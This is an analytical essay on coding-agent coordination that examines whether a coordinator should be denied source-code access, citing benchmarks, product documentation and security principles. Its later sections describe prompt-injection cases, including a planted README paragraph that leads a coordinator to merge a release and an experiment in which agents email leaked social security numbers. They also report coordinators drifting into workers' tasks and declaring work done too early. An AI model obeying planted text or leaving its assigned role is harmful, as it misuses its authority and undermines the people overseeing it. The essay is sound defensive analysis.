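# Keeping a coordinating AI agent from reading source code

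## The coordinating agent, its workers and the missing read access

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do programming work. It searches a code repository, opens and changes files, and runs tests, with little human help between steps. Some jobs go to several agents at once. One of them, the coordinator, splits the job into tasks, assigns them to the other agents, called workers, and decides what happens next. Each worker carries out one task. In some products the coordinator can open the code as freely as its workers can, but some designers prevent it from opening, searching or listing the repository's files. The coordinator then has no *source access* and has to run the job using what the workers send back.

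### A model calling tools in a loop

The language model in an agent only produces text, so it cannot open a file by itself. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how the software around the model runs tools for it in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model outputs either a final message or a tool call, such as a shell command that prints the file README.md. If it outputs a tool call, the software runs the command, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model outputs a final message.

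Since the software executes every call, an agent's list of tools determines what it can access. An agent with a file-reading tool can read source code, and so can an agent with an unrestricted shell, even if nobody intended it to.

Whatever the agent reads also stays in the prompt and takes up space in the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens (roughly, word fragments) the model can handle in one query, including both input and output. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls for a single request, and Bolin warns that this can exhaust the window. When a conversation passes a certain length, Codex compacts it by replacing the accumulated items with a shorter list that represents them.

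Suppose a web shop with 400 source files logs customers out at random, and nobody knows why. If files average 2,500 tokens, the whole code base comes to a million tokens. A single agent that opens 40 files one after another ends up with 100,000 tokens of source in its prompt, most of it irrelevant to the fault. Each query also resends the files already read, so with *n* files of *k* tokens each, the queries made after each reading carry *k·n(n+1)/2* tokens of source in total, here about two million. Bolin acknowledges that the traffic grows quadratically, but adds that caching keeps the work of running the model linear as long as the beginning of the prompt does not change.

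### How a coordinator and its workers divide the job

Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the documentation for an experimental feature of the company's coding agent, describes one way for several agents to share the reading. One session, the lead, puts tasks on a shared list. Each task is pending, in progress or completed, and no one can claim a task until the tasks it depends on are complete. The lead starts further sessions, called "teammates", and gives each a written prompt. Each teammate has its own context window and loads the project's general instructions but none of the lead's conversation. When a teammate stops, the software notifies the lead and passes on the teammate's final answer.

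Vendors use many names for these roles (orchestrator, manager, subagent), but their agents communicate in much the same way. The coordinating agent sends a worker a *brief*, the written instructions for one task, and the worker sends back a *report* when the task ends.

The web shop has a coordinator and three workers. One worker might look at how the shop issues its login cookies, another at how the servers store sessions (the records of who is logged in), and the third at what the developers changed in the weeks before the first complaints. If each worker reads 40 files, it fills its own context window with 100,000 tokens of source code. If each then writes a 500-token report, the coordinator reads 1,500 tokens. Anthropic recommends teams for this sort of fault because a lone agent tends to find one plausible explanation and stop looking. In its example, an app exits after one message,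 and five teammates each take a theory and try to disprove the others'. Anthropic gives no measurements to support this advice and warns that a team uses significantly more tokens than a single session.

However, the coordinator uses less of its context window because it delegates the reading, which it can do without any restriction on its access. A coordinator that has full source access but leaves the reading to its workers has the same short prompt. Removing the access only guarantees that the coordinator can't read the code itself.

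### Four grades of restriction

"The coordinator does not touch the code" can describe quite different arrangements. We can compare four of them by what each would let the coordinator see when a worker repairs the web shop's login cookie.

| Grade | What the coordinator can do | What it sees of the cookie repair |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | Open, search and change any file | Any file it chooses to open; it can also redo the repair itself |
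| Read-only | Open and search any file, change none | Any file it chooses to open; a worker must make any correction |
| Diffs and tests | View the lines a worker changed and the output of tests | The changed lines, a little of their surroundings, and which tests passed |
| Reports only | Read reports and the status of tasks | The worker's own account, and a task marked as complete |

The lead in Anthropic's agent teams is an ordinary Claude Code session and has full access by default. According to the documentation, the lead sometimes starts on the tasks itself instead of waiting for its teammates. A user can switch the lead into plan mode, which is read-only.

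Clear examples of the diffs-and-tests grade are harder to find. *SWE-Team-Bench* (Wang, Yuan and Jiang, 2026) puts four or five agents into a simulated software organisation, each acting for a different person, and has them repair a fault together. The agent in charge of testing can view the diff (the list of changed lines), run the tests and submit the finished patch, but it has no tool for reading or searching the repository. This agent is more a gatekeeper than a coordinator, and the paper is not quite consistent about what it can read, because the formal description allows every agent to read the shared repository. The tool list is probably the better guide, because agents in the benchmark can act only through their tools.

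Agent Teams Lite, a framework for delegating development work, has its coordinator work only from reports. The coordinator tracks which planning documents exist and how many tasks are done. Workers read, write and test the code, and each returns a status, a one-paragraph summary, a list of the documents it produced, a suggested next step and any risks. The coding tool Explyt has a similar Orchestrator mode, which leaves reading and changing files to subagents.

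Descriptions often conflate the diffs-and-tests grade with the reports-only grade. *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (Liu, 2026) tests a pipeline in which an expensive "manager" model without repository access directs a cheap worker model. Liu writes that the manager "never sees code directly" and works only from text reports. But the manager also reviews every valid patch before approving it, and its plans should ideally give the exact changes as find-and-replace blocks. Writing such a block requires having the text to find, so the reports must quote code. Readers who take the description literally will credit reports-only management with results from a looser arrangement.

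This matters because a diff is source code, so a coordinator that reads diffs reads the parts of the program selected by the worker's edits. Suppose the worker corrects the cookie's lifetime in one file of the web shop but overlooks a second file that also sets it. The diff shows a sensible change but nothing from the second file. A coordinator with read-only access could search for that file. A coordinator that receives only reports would not see even the first change unless the worker pasted it into the report, which the reports-only grade does not forbid.

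### One cycle in Roo Code

Roo Code, a discontinued extension for the code editor VS Code, had a coordinator called Orchestrator mode that worked only from reports. Roo Code (2026) told users in April that the extension would end on May 15. According to the feature's documentation, *Boomerang Tasks*, Orchestrator mode could not read files, write files, run commands or call external tool servers, mainly because the developers wanted to keep file contents out of its context.

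The coordinator delegated all work by calling a tool named `new_task`. The call's `mode` field selected the kind of worker, such as Code, Architect or Debug, and its `message` field held the brief. By default, the user had to approve the new task. The coordinator then paused, and the worker started with a separate conversation history. The worker inherited none of the coordinator's history, so the coordinator had to put anything it wanted the worker to know in `message`. When the worker finished, it called a second tool, `attempt_completion`, and put a summary in the `result` field. The coordinator then resumed and received only that summary from the worker's session.

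For the web shop, the first `message` might read: "The shop logs customers out at random. Find every place where the code creates, renews or deletes a session. Change nothing. List the files and explain what each one does." A worker in Debug mode opens some thirty files, runs a few searches, and returns a paragraph that names six of the files. The file contents and search results stay in the worker's context, and the coordinator writes its next brief from the paragraph. The coordinator pauses while each worker runs, so the three workers would run one at a time, whereas Anthropic's teammates work in parallel.

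Roo Code also published the mode's instructions. They required every brief to contain the necessary context, a clearly defined scope, an order to do only the work described, and a request for a summary at the end. The coordinator was to treat that summary as the "source of truth" about what the worker had completed. It had no other record of the work, so it could check a summary only by sending out another worker.

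A user who found this too strict could add reading to the mode's permissions, making it a read-only coordinator. Kilo's *Using Agents* reports that Kilo, a similar tool, has gone further and deprecated its own Orchestrator now that its agents with full tool access can also delegate.

### Least privilege and separation of duties

The security principle of least privilege seems to fit a coordinator without source access. It is one of eight principles for designing protection into computers that Saltzer and Schroeder listed in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). It holds that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They recommended it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody misuses a privilege. They gave the military rule of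 need-to-know as an example.

People easily confuse least privilege with separation of duties, the principle that no user should have enough privileges to misuse a system alone. NIST's *SoD*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, gives the example that the person who authorises a paycheck should not also be able to prepare it. Saltzer and Schroeder's list includes a closely related idea, a lock that needs two keys held by different people. Least privilege limits an agent to the powers its job requires, while separation of duties keeps one agent from holding two powers that are dangerous together, even if its job needs both. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues contains a clear example of separation of duties, since only the agent that implements the repair can edit the repository and only the agent in charge of testing can submit the patch.

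Separation of duties is a good reason to stop the web shop's coordinator from writing code, because otherwise it could write the cookie repair and declare the job finished without anyone else checking the repair. It isn't a reason to stop the coordinator from reading code. An accountant who can inspect every paycheck but can't prepare any still satisfies the principle. The only security principle that could justify the missing read access is least privilege, which applies only if the coordinator can do its job without seeing the code.

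Whether a coordinator can plan the work without reading the code probably depends on the task. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) argue in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that this variation makes least privilege hard to define for agents in general. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance. An agent's purpose comes from the user's request, and the next request may change it. A coordinator asked to add a new banner to the web shop's front page can write a decent brief from the request alone. If it is asked to fix the random logouts, it does not know which of the 400 files deal with sessions, or whether the fault is in the code at all.

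Some researchers have tested the effect of withholding repository access. *SWE-Manager* (2026) includes a comparison in which a model picks the best of several proposed fixes, once from the issue and the proposals alone and once with the chance to inspect the repository first. Liu tested a whole pipeline. Claude Sonnet 4.6, managing the weaker GPT-5-mini without repository access, resolved 124 of 200 real software issues. Sonnet working alone with full access resolved 120, and GPT-5-mini alone resolved 101. A gap of four issues is too small to rank the first two, but the manager's planning clearly helped. However, the manager still saw code that workers quoted to it and patches that it reviewed, and the worker was told to use its own judgment on the first attempt. The experiment therefore suggests that a planner can manage without fetching code itself, but does not show that it can manage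 without seeing any code.

A coordinator never strictly needs direct access to the code, because it can send a worker to open any file and report on it. The same is true of almost any other privilege it could delegate, so "necessary" is too strict a test if taken literally. A more useful test is whether the coordinator does its job about as well, without too much overhead, when only workers can read the code.

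The same workers also weaken the protection. Saltzer and Schroeder mostly analyzed direct access, but conceded that there seems to be no conceptual reason to distinguish it from indirect access, such as asking a database for the average of figures that one may not see. A coordinator's *effective authority* is everything it can learn or cause, including through the workers it commands. The web shop's coordinator cannot open the file that sets the login cookie, but it can order a worker to quote the whole file or delete it. Removing the coordinator's source access changes what enters its context window without a request. How much this also limits the damage from a bad decision depends on what the workers are allowed to do.

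## Using the restriction to keep the coordinator on its job

Apart from security, designers withhold source access from a coordinator because file contents crowd its context window and because a coordinator that can do the workers' job tends to start doing it. Roo Code gave both reasons under the name "context poisoning", meaning that irrelevant or excessive information lowers the model's performance and distracts it from its task.

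The evidence for the two reasons differs a lot. Researchers have measured the effects of a crowded context in many experiments, though seldom with coordinators. Most public information about coordinators straying from their role comes from product documentation.

### What the coordinator's context holds

A coordinator that reads 40 of the web shop's files itself ends up with 100,000 tokens of source in its context. If it instead hands out twelve tasks, each with a 300-token brief and a 400-token report, it holds 12 × (300 + 400) = 8,400 tokens, about a twelfth as much. The briefs count because whatever the coordinator writes stays in its context.

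The workers still read the 40 files, and they may well read some of them twice, so the team saves no reading. For very small files, delegation doesn't save space in the coordinator's context window either. A brief and a report together take 700 tokens, so asking a worker about a 500-token configuration file uses more space than opening it.

The saving also depends on short reports. In February 2026 Anthropic fixed a bug in Claude Code that returned a background agent's raw transcript, instead of its final answer, to the session that had started it. Removing the coordinator's reading tools would not have kept that transcript out of its context. In March Anthropic made subagents' final reports more concise to save tokens.

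### Running out of room

The 100,000 tokens of source fill half of a 200,000-token context window, but only a tenth of the million-token window of Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic added to Claude Code on November 9, 2026. Rereading cached text with Fable 5.2 costs $0.20 per million tokens, so keeping the source in context adds only two cents to each later query.

Lack of room is therefore a weak reason to ban reading on a job the size of the logout fault, but a better one on long jobs. Reading all 400 of the shop's files would fill even the million-token window. A coordinator that uses 700 tokens per task could hand out over a thousand tasks before filling it, not counting its instructions and its own reasoning.

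When the context does fill up, the software compacts the conversation and can lose something important. Another bug that Anthropic fixed in February made Claude Code sessions lose the read-only plan mode after compaction, so the model switched from planning to implementing.

### Distraction while room remains

A model can also get worse long before its window is full. For this reason, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines *effective context length* as the largest context at which a model still meets a chosen standard of reliability on a particular kind of work. One of its examples is LONGCODEU, a 2025 benchmark that tested nine models on eight tasks in understanding long code. Performance dropped substantially beyond 32,000 tokens, although the models' advertised windows ranged from 128,000 to one million. The web shop's coordinator would pass 32,000 tokens with its thirteenth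 file. Newer models may stay reliable at larger contexts.

Researchers disagree about whether input length alone harms performance. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding. Even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information, their performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, though it stayed well within the lengths they supported. Performance fell similarly when the evidence came immediately before the question.

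Yinuo Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, attributes the errors to competing statements instead, at least in lookup tasks. Liu had five small open models retrieve a value from a long text. When the rest of the text was neutral filler, the models were right 97% to 100% of the time. When the filler consisted of statements in the same format as the evidence, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. One statement that gave the queried item a different value multiplied the loss by 9 to 110.

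Liu also checked the method behind the claim that length alone hurts performance. The method masks the filler so that the model cannot use it. In the retrieval task, masking the filler lowered accuracy by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it at all. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, masked filler still lowered accuracy by 11 to 18 points. The objection is therefore convincing for retrieval but not yet for reasoning, and the largest model Liu tested had only three billion parameters.

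If competition is the main problem, source code is a bad thing to fill a context with. Forty files from one web shop are likely to contain several functions that renew a session and several settings with nearly the same name. Old copies add to the confusion. If a worker raises the cookie's lifetime from 15 minutes to 24 hours, a coordinator that opened the file before and after the change has both values in its prompt. *CORVUS* (2026) proposes a way to stop duplicate and outdated file contents from piling up in a coding agent's context. Claude Code has moved the other way on repeated reads of an unchanged file. It used to answer them with a short notice, but since November 3 it has returned the contents again, according to Anthropic.

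Reports can also conflict. If one worker reports a lifetime of 15 minutes and a later one reports 24 hours, the coordinator has two different values within 800 tokens. Withholding the code probably makes such conflicts rarer, but it can't rule them out.

Tests on longer coding work give mixed results. *LoCoBench-Agent* (2025) compared agents on software tasks at four levels of difficulty, with different context lengths. Comprehension scores stayed between 0.71 and 0.75 at every level, and several models improved from the easiest level to the hardest. Because length and difficulty changed together, the benchmark doesn't separate their effects.

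*FronTalk* (2026) has models build web pages over many turns of conversation, with contexts that easily exceed 100,000 tokens. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the length fairly well, while Claude 4 Sonnet's performance started strong and then dropped sharply. A smaller context window improved Claude's results, even with a limit of 10,000 tokens, but that check covered only 12 conversations, and Claude still did much worse than in a single turn.

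The experiment most similar to coordination is on web search. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four large open models with context windows of roughly 200,000 to 256,000 tokens. As the record of a search grew, the models increasingly gave up or submitted wrong answers that they had marked as uncertain, long before the window was full. Failed attempts in the context made this more likely. Telling the models to keep searching barely helped. On one benchmark, it lowered the share of GLM-4.7's searches that ended this way from 58.2% to 57.8%.

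The researchers then let the main agent hand parts of the search to subagents that returned only summaries. Average accuracy rose from 54.4% to 64.9% for Qwen3.5 and from 51.8% to 57.5% for GLM-4.7. GLM-4.7 did better, at 60.4%, when it instead summarised its own history whenever that history grew too long. Part of the gain probably came from extra searching. On BrowseComp, one of the three benchmarks, Qwen3.5 made about 57 tool calls per question with subagents and 22 without. Xia and colleagues describe such methods as ways of getting a model to explore further. The main agent decided when to delegate, so the experiment supports delegation but doesn't test a ban on doing the work directly.

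*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) attributes the decline to the number of steps rather than the length of the context. If each step succeeds with probability *r*, a task of *H* dependent steps succeeds with probability *r^H*. Success followed this pattern in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Mittal then gave the models a shortened history while keeping the number of steps the same. Each doubling of the steps lowered the log-odds of success by 0.69 with the shortened history, compared with 0.44 with the full history.

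That result is a good argument against cutting a coordinator's record of its own decisions. It is a weaker argument for letting the coordinator read source code, because the shortened histories removed the models' earlier reasoning, which a coordinator keeps even if it never opens a file. The tasks were also synthetic, and the models included old ones such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. In its projections for well-known benchmarks, the paper reports a 42% success rate at eight steps, but its formula and average reliability of 0.61 give about 2%.

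The formula does show a limit of delegation. Suppose each step of the web shop investigation has a 99% chance of being right. The probability that forty dependent reads all succeed is then 0.99^40, or about 67%. Moving the reads to workers adds twelve acts of delegation, and if every step still has to be right, the probability drops to 0.99^52, or about 59%. By this calculation, delegation improves the odds only if some tasks don't depend on each other, or if somebody notices a bad report and has the work redone.

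The case for keeping irrelevant and contradictory text away from a coordinator is reasonable, but none of these experiments measures how much a current model gains from it. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) argues that the value of managing context depends on the size of the context window and the strength of the model, because compaction can leave a weaker model without some of the information it needs.

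A coordinator can get most of the benefit without a ban. Claude Code has an Explore subagent for searching a code base, and Anthropic explains that using it keeps the results out of the main conversation. The main session can still open files itself. In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, Garg (2026) also values subagents for keeping material out of the orchestrator's context, and recommends explicit rules about when to delegate. The added benefit of a ban therefore depends on how often coordinators open files they should have left to a worker.

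### When the coordinator starts doing the work

*Role drift* occurs when a coordinator starts doing the workers' job instead of assigning it. Anthropic's documentation of October 2026 still mentions the problem and suggests telling the lead to wait until its teammates have completed their tasks. *Agent Teams*, from the rival tool CodeBuddy Code, similarly warns that by default the lead may implement tasks itself rather than wait. Osmani (2026), in *Claude Code Swarms*, calls the problem common and describes the lead as "getting distracted". None of these sources gives a rate, compares models or estimates the harm.

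Drift could do harm in the web shop. Suppose a worker reports that the login cookie expires too early and starts fixing the problem. The lead opens the same file to check, spots the wrong number and changes it. Anthropic warns that two teammates who edit the same file overwrite each other's work, and a lead that edits alongside a teammate runs the same risk. Meanwhile, two other reports are waiting, and the lead's context now contains a file it didn't need to read.

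The coordinator probably reads source files itself because opening a file takes one tool call and gives an immediate answer, whereas delegating means writing a brief and waiting for a report.

Asking the coordinator to wait is an *instructed restriction*, one that exists only in the model's instructions. Removing its tools is an *enforced restriction*, one that the surrounding software imposes and the model cannot override. Enforcement is attractive here because a coordinator that drifts from its job has often already failed to follow an instruction to delegate.

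However, the designer still has to decide which tools to remove. A coordinator that can't edit files or run commands can't repair the cookie, however much it reads, so drift into implementation is a reason to choose the read-only grade. A ban on reading is needed only to prevent drift into investigation, where the coordinator itself reads through the forty files to find the fault. Anthropic, CodeBuddy and Osmani all describe leads that implement. Only Roo Code complained about reading, and it gave no figures. The documented cases of drift therefore mostly support removing write access, which is a much milder restriction than stopping the coordinator from reading code.

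Removing tools also does not fix other coordination failures. Anthropic notes that a lead sometimes decides the team has finished before all tasks are complete. CodeBuddy recommends its restricted mode for this problem too, but it is unclear why that would help, since a lead that cannot open the code has less evidence for judging whether the work is done.

Some coordinators delegate too much. HatchWorks, a consultancy, writes that Claude Opus 4.6 tends to start subagents for work that the main session could do faster and more cheaply. A coordinator without source access has to write a brief, start a worker and read a report even to correct one misspelled word on the web shop's front page.

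Anthropic was still adjusting this behaviour in November 2026. If safety filters stop a subagent mid-task, Claude Code has, since November 6, instructed the main session to retry with a narrower prompt or inform the user "instead of doing the work itself", as Anthropic puts it. It is unclear from the entry whether earlier versions told the session to take over or only failed to discourage it. Anthropic made this change through an instruction and did not alter the session's tools.

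### The restriction in Roo Code, Kilo Code and Claude Code

Roo Code's Orchestrator was originally a custom mode that users had to configure, and became built-in in version 3.14.3. The documentation contradicts itself about what the mode could do. *Boomerang Tasks* says it had none of the tools for direct work, but *Using Modes* lists permissions including reading, browsing, running commands, using external tool servers and editing the files that configure modes.

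Neither page has a date, so the documentation doesn't show which permissions applied when. The stricter account seems right for at least some versions, because it gives a reason for the restriction and its recipe for adding reading to the mode would be pointless if the mode could already read. *Using Modes* may describe an earlier or later version, or it may contain a mistake. The discrepancy makes it harder to learn from users' experience, since someone who praises or criticises Roo Code's Orchestrator may have used a coordinator that could read the whole repository. The mode's end in May 2026 isn't informative either, because the entire extension closed.

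Kilo Code adopted the mode from Roo Code in Kilo Code version 4.19.1. In the announcement, Kilo Code gave much the same reason as Roo Code, that separate contexts for subtasks keep the main workflow uncluttered. Kilo Code's *Orchestrator Mode* lists code diffs and file analysis results as examples of this clutter.

Kilo Code later rebuilt the extension and dropped that approach. Version 7.1.10, released by March 31, 2026, marked the Orchestrator as deprecated. NewReleases' *Kilo-Org/kilocode v7.1.10* credits the change to a community contributor. Kilo Code told users that they no longer needed a dedicated orchestrator because other agents could now delegate. The old mode remains for now, with permission to create tasks and use a subagent that explores the code base, but Kilo Code plans to remove the mode in a future release.

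This explanation concerns delegation, not reading. The Orchestrator could hand out subtasks but was restricted from doing the work directly. Once other agents could also hand out subtasks, users no longer had to accept that restriction to delegate work. Kilo's decision suggests that its makers did not value the restriction enough to keep a separate mode for it, but it does not show that restricted coordinators performed worse.

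Claude Code's version was called *delegate mode*. Anthropic released agent teams as a research preview on February 5, 2026, in version 2.1.32, and Osmani described delegate mode the same day. Pressing Shift+Tab limited the lead to managing tasks and starting, messaging and stopping teammates, with "No code touching". By October, the agent teams documentation no longer mentioned the mode.

It is unclear when and why delegate mode disappeared. Anthropic recorded neither its arrival nor its removal in the changelog entries from January 7 to March 12, 2026. The lead's job changed in other ways over the same months. In February, according to Osmani, the lead could reject a teammate's plan and send it back for revision. In the October version, Claude Code approves the plan as soon as it arrives, without review by the lead. Anthropic may therefore have removed delegate mode as part of a wider redesign,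 for reasons that had little to do with how well it worked.

CodeBuddy still documented a delegate mode in August 2026. In this mode, the lead agent can start and stop workers, send messages, ask the user questions and return structured output, but it cannot read files, run commands or edit code. The restriction applies only to the lead, and workers have full tool access by default because they need it to do the work.

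The withdrawals show that these products did not need a separate restricted mode, at least once their ordinary agents could delegate. They do not show whether the restriction reduced drift or improved the code. The companies may have withdrawn the modes because few people used them, because newer models need less restraint, or to simplify the menu. Neither company published a comparison that would distinguish these explanations.

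Such a comparison is feasible. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (July 2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. A similar test of the restriction would give one coordinator the same jobs with and without reading tools, and count how many jobs it completed and how often it took over a worker's task. The manager-worker experiment in *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* provides evidence on completed jobs, but it did not test role drift.

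## Using the restriction against hostile text and leaks

A coordinator that never opens files can't read instructions hidden in them. This is a security reason for the restriction, separate from keeping the coordinator on its job. A language model receives its orders and the material it works on as one stream of text, and Willison (2025) points out in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that nobody knows a reliable way to make it follow only the orders. In *prompt injection*, an attacker exploits this weakness by putting text where an agent will read it, and the agent treats the text as an instruction.

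### From a README to a release

Suppose the web shop's coordinator can approve changes, merge them into the main version of the code and publish a release. The shop handles its login cookies with an outside library, and an attacker has added a paragraph to the library's README that presents publishing a certain change as a routine step for AI agents. A coordinator with source access opens the README while looking for the logout fault, which brings the paragraph into its context. The model treats the paragraph as an instruction and outputs a call to the merge tool, which the software runs because the coordinator has permission to merge. A code comment could have the same effect, and the attacker doesn't need an account at the shop.

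Security engineers call a program in this position a *confused deputy*. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, follows the standard definition of the term as a program tricked by a less privileged program into misusing its authority. In the web shop, the merge tool works properly and the permission check gives the right answer, but the decision came from somebody who has no right to merge. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, call language-model agents confused deputies "by construction" because they act on natural-language instructions that may be hostile.

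The coordinator is a better target for an attacker than any one worker because it may be the only agent that can publish, and it writes the briefs that all the workers treat as orders.

Models differ widely in how often they obey planted text. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a test by the security company Gray Swan in which all 13 frontier models complied with some attacks, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5% over 272,000 attacks. Even at 0.5%, an attacker who can make 200 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995^200). In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 attacks against each of five models in small teams of agents with no special defence. The attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5, and never against GPT-5.5. The researchers warn that the GPT-5.5 result doesn't show immunity, because attackers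 who adapt to a model have broken every frontier model in larger tests.

Training agents to ignore every instruction they find would not work either, because a worker has to follow the README when it gives the command for running the tests. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that an attack differs from this kind of instruction in where the text came from and how far it changes the task, and current agents have trouble telling where a text came from.

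### Attacks that arrive in a report

Withholding the files closes only the direct route. A worker still reads the README, and the coordinator still reads the worker's report.

*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested such an arrangement with a company database in place of a repository. An orchestrator without database access directed two workers, one that queried the database and one that sent email. A public table listed employees, and a private table held their social security numbers. The querying worker could reach the private table only when the person asking had permission to see it. The attacker, who lacked permission, planted text in the public table and waited for a colleague who had it to ask something harmless, such as which department Mark works in.

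The attack succeeded only if the querying worker fetched the private numbers, its answer led the orchestrator to order an email, and the other worker sent the numbers to the attacker's address. Naik and colleagues ran each of five models 3,000 times. GPT-4.1-mini leaked the numbers about once in every 4 to 9 queries, Gemini 2.5 Flash once in 9 to 20, and GPT-4.1 once in 17 to 56. The reasoning model o4-mini leaked them once in all its runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 never did.

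They then mixed the models. With Claude Sonnet 4 as orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini as the workers, the system leaked once in every 6 to 16 queries. Sonnet had often recognised the planted text as suspicious when it saw the text directly, but here the weaker worker paraphrased it, and the paraphrase no longer looked like an attack. With the roles reversed, four of the six test conditions produced no leaks, and the other two leaked once in 84 and once in 250 queries.

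This is a problem for reports-only coordination, because people often split the work so that an expensive model can direct cheap ones. The coordinator then sees hostile text only after the models most vulnerable to it have rewritten it, and a strong coordinator might have been safer reading the original.

Naik and colleagues also tested whether putting an orchestrator between the user and the querying worker helps. The attacker tried to get the private numbers copied into the public table. GPT-4.1 copied them roughly three to five times as often with an orchestrator as without one, while Gemini 2.5 Flash copied them somewhat less often with one. The researchers found no consistent pattern across models. The models date from 2025, and newer ones probably resist these particular attacks better, but the experiment gives no reason to treat a coordinator that can't see the data as a defence in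 itself.

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov studied attacks on the messages that agents use to coordinate in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025). In what they call control-flow hijacking, hostile content from a web page or local file alters the information that determines which agent acts next and what it does. The users had made ordinary requests, but the systems ran the attacker's code. The attacks worked even where earlier kinds of prompt injection had failed against the same models and frameworks. Teams of coding agents pass around a lot of this information. Workers in Agent Teams Lite, for example, return a status and a suggested next step, and a coordinator is more likely to act on those than on a stray remark in a summary.

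### Biba's rule

In the 1970s Kenneth Biba, a researcher at the MITRE Corporation, worked out rules to keep unreliable information from corrupting reliable information. His strict integrity rule forbids a program to read data less trusted than itself, whereas military secrecy rules forbid people to read material above their clearance. In a milder version, the program may read less trusted data, but its trust level then drops to that of the data.

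The rule gives the missing source access a clearer justification than need-to-know does, but it draws the line in a different place. Code that the shop's own developers wrote and reviewed may be as trustworthy as the coordinator's instructions, and then the rule doesn't forbid reading it. The outside library is less trusted, and so is any report by a worker that has read the library. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, express this with labels. Whatever derives from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted:

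trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted

The symbol ⊔ stands for combining two labels. By this logic, a coordinator that can't open the README but reads a free-text report about it still breaks Biba's rule.

### Three designs that hide untrusted text from the planner

The simplest way to obey the rule is to finish planning before anybody reads anything untrusted. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends this for agents in general and notes that the planner may then need no tools. Planted text can't add a step to a finished plan, though it can still corrupt the data passed from one step to the next. The method is too rigid for the random logouts, because nobody can plan the repair until a worker has found the fault.

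Willison's dual-LLM pattern lets a system keep planning while it works. It consists of two language models and an ordinary program called the controller. The *privileged* model plans and calls tools but sees only trusted text, mainly the user's request. The *quarantined* model reads everything else and has no tools.

In Willison's example, a user wants a summary of the latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it, stores it and returns only a name, $VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller passes the real text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2. The privileged model then has the controller display $VAR2 to the user. It directs these steps without receiving any text from the email or the summary. As an exception, Willison allows the privileged model to receive an answer from a fixed set of categories,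 once ordinary software has checked that the answer is one of them.

A coordinator without source access resembles Willison's privileged model, but its workers are much less restricted than his quarantined model. He expects the quarantined model to "go rogue at any moment" and makes it harmless by giving it no tools. The web shop's workers read hostile text and can also edit files and run commands, so an attacker who hijacks one may not need the coordinator.

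The dual-LLM pattern also has a gap, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind identified in 2025 when they introduced their system CaMeL. Suppose the shop's owner asks the coordinator to upgrade whichever library the latest bug report blames. The quarantined model extracts the library's name, and the privileged model orders the upgrade without seeing the name. The plan matches the owner's request, but whoever wrote the bug report has chosen what the shop installs.

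CaMeL closes this gap by tracking data. The privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, and a special interpreter runs it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how the interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. A policy for the shop could block the installation of a library whose name comes from a bug report, or require the owner's approval first.

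Debenedetti and colleagues admit that writing and maintaining these policies is a burden. CaMeL also checks one call at a time while the plan runs, so it can't easily express a requirement on the whole job, such as that every incident ticket must eventually close. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore add a check of the complete plan before the first tool runs.

FIDES, the Microsoft system that Costa and colleagues built, is more flexible. It labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted and as public or secret, and it hides a result behind a variable name only if showing it would lower the trust level of the planner's context. As under Biba's milder rule, the planner may open the variable anyway, but its context then counts as untrusted, and the software blocks consequential actions from that point on.

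FIDES also ranks answers by how much information they can carry. The planner can ask a quarantined model a yes-or-no question about hidden text and read the answer, which carries at most one bit. A policy may then permit consequential actions even though the bit came from an untrusted source. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their benchmark runs, so their results don't show how safe this exception is.

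### What the protection costs

Most of the measurements come from AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated office tasks involving email, banking, travel and Slack messages. Costa and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o. 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, and none succeeded against FIDES with its policies. Without attacks, the ordinary agent completed 84% of the tasks, averaged over the four areas, and FIDES completed 50%. An ordinary agent under the same policies completed 42%, so hiding text behind variables recovered some of the loss. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 used the variables better than GPT-4o did.

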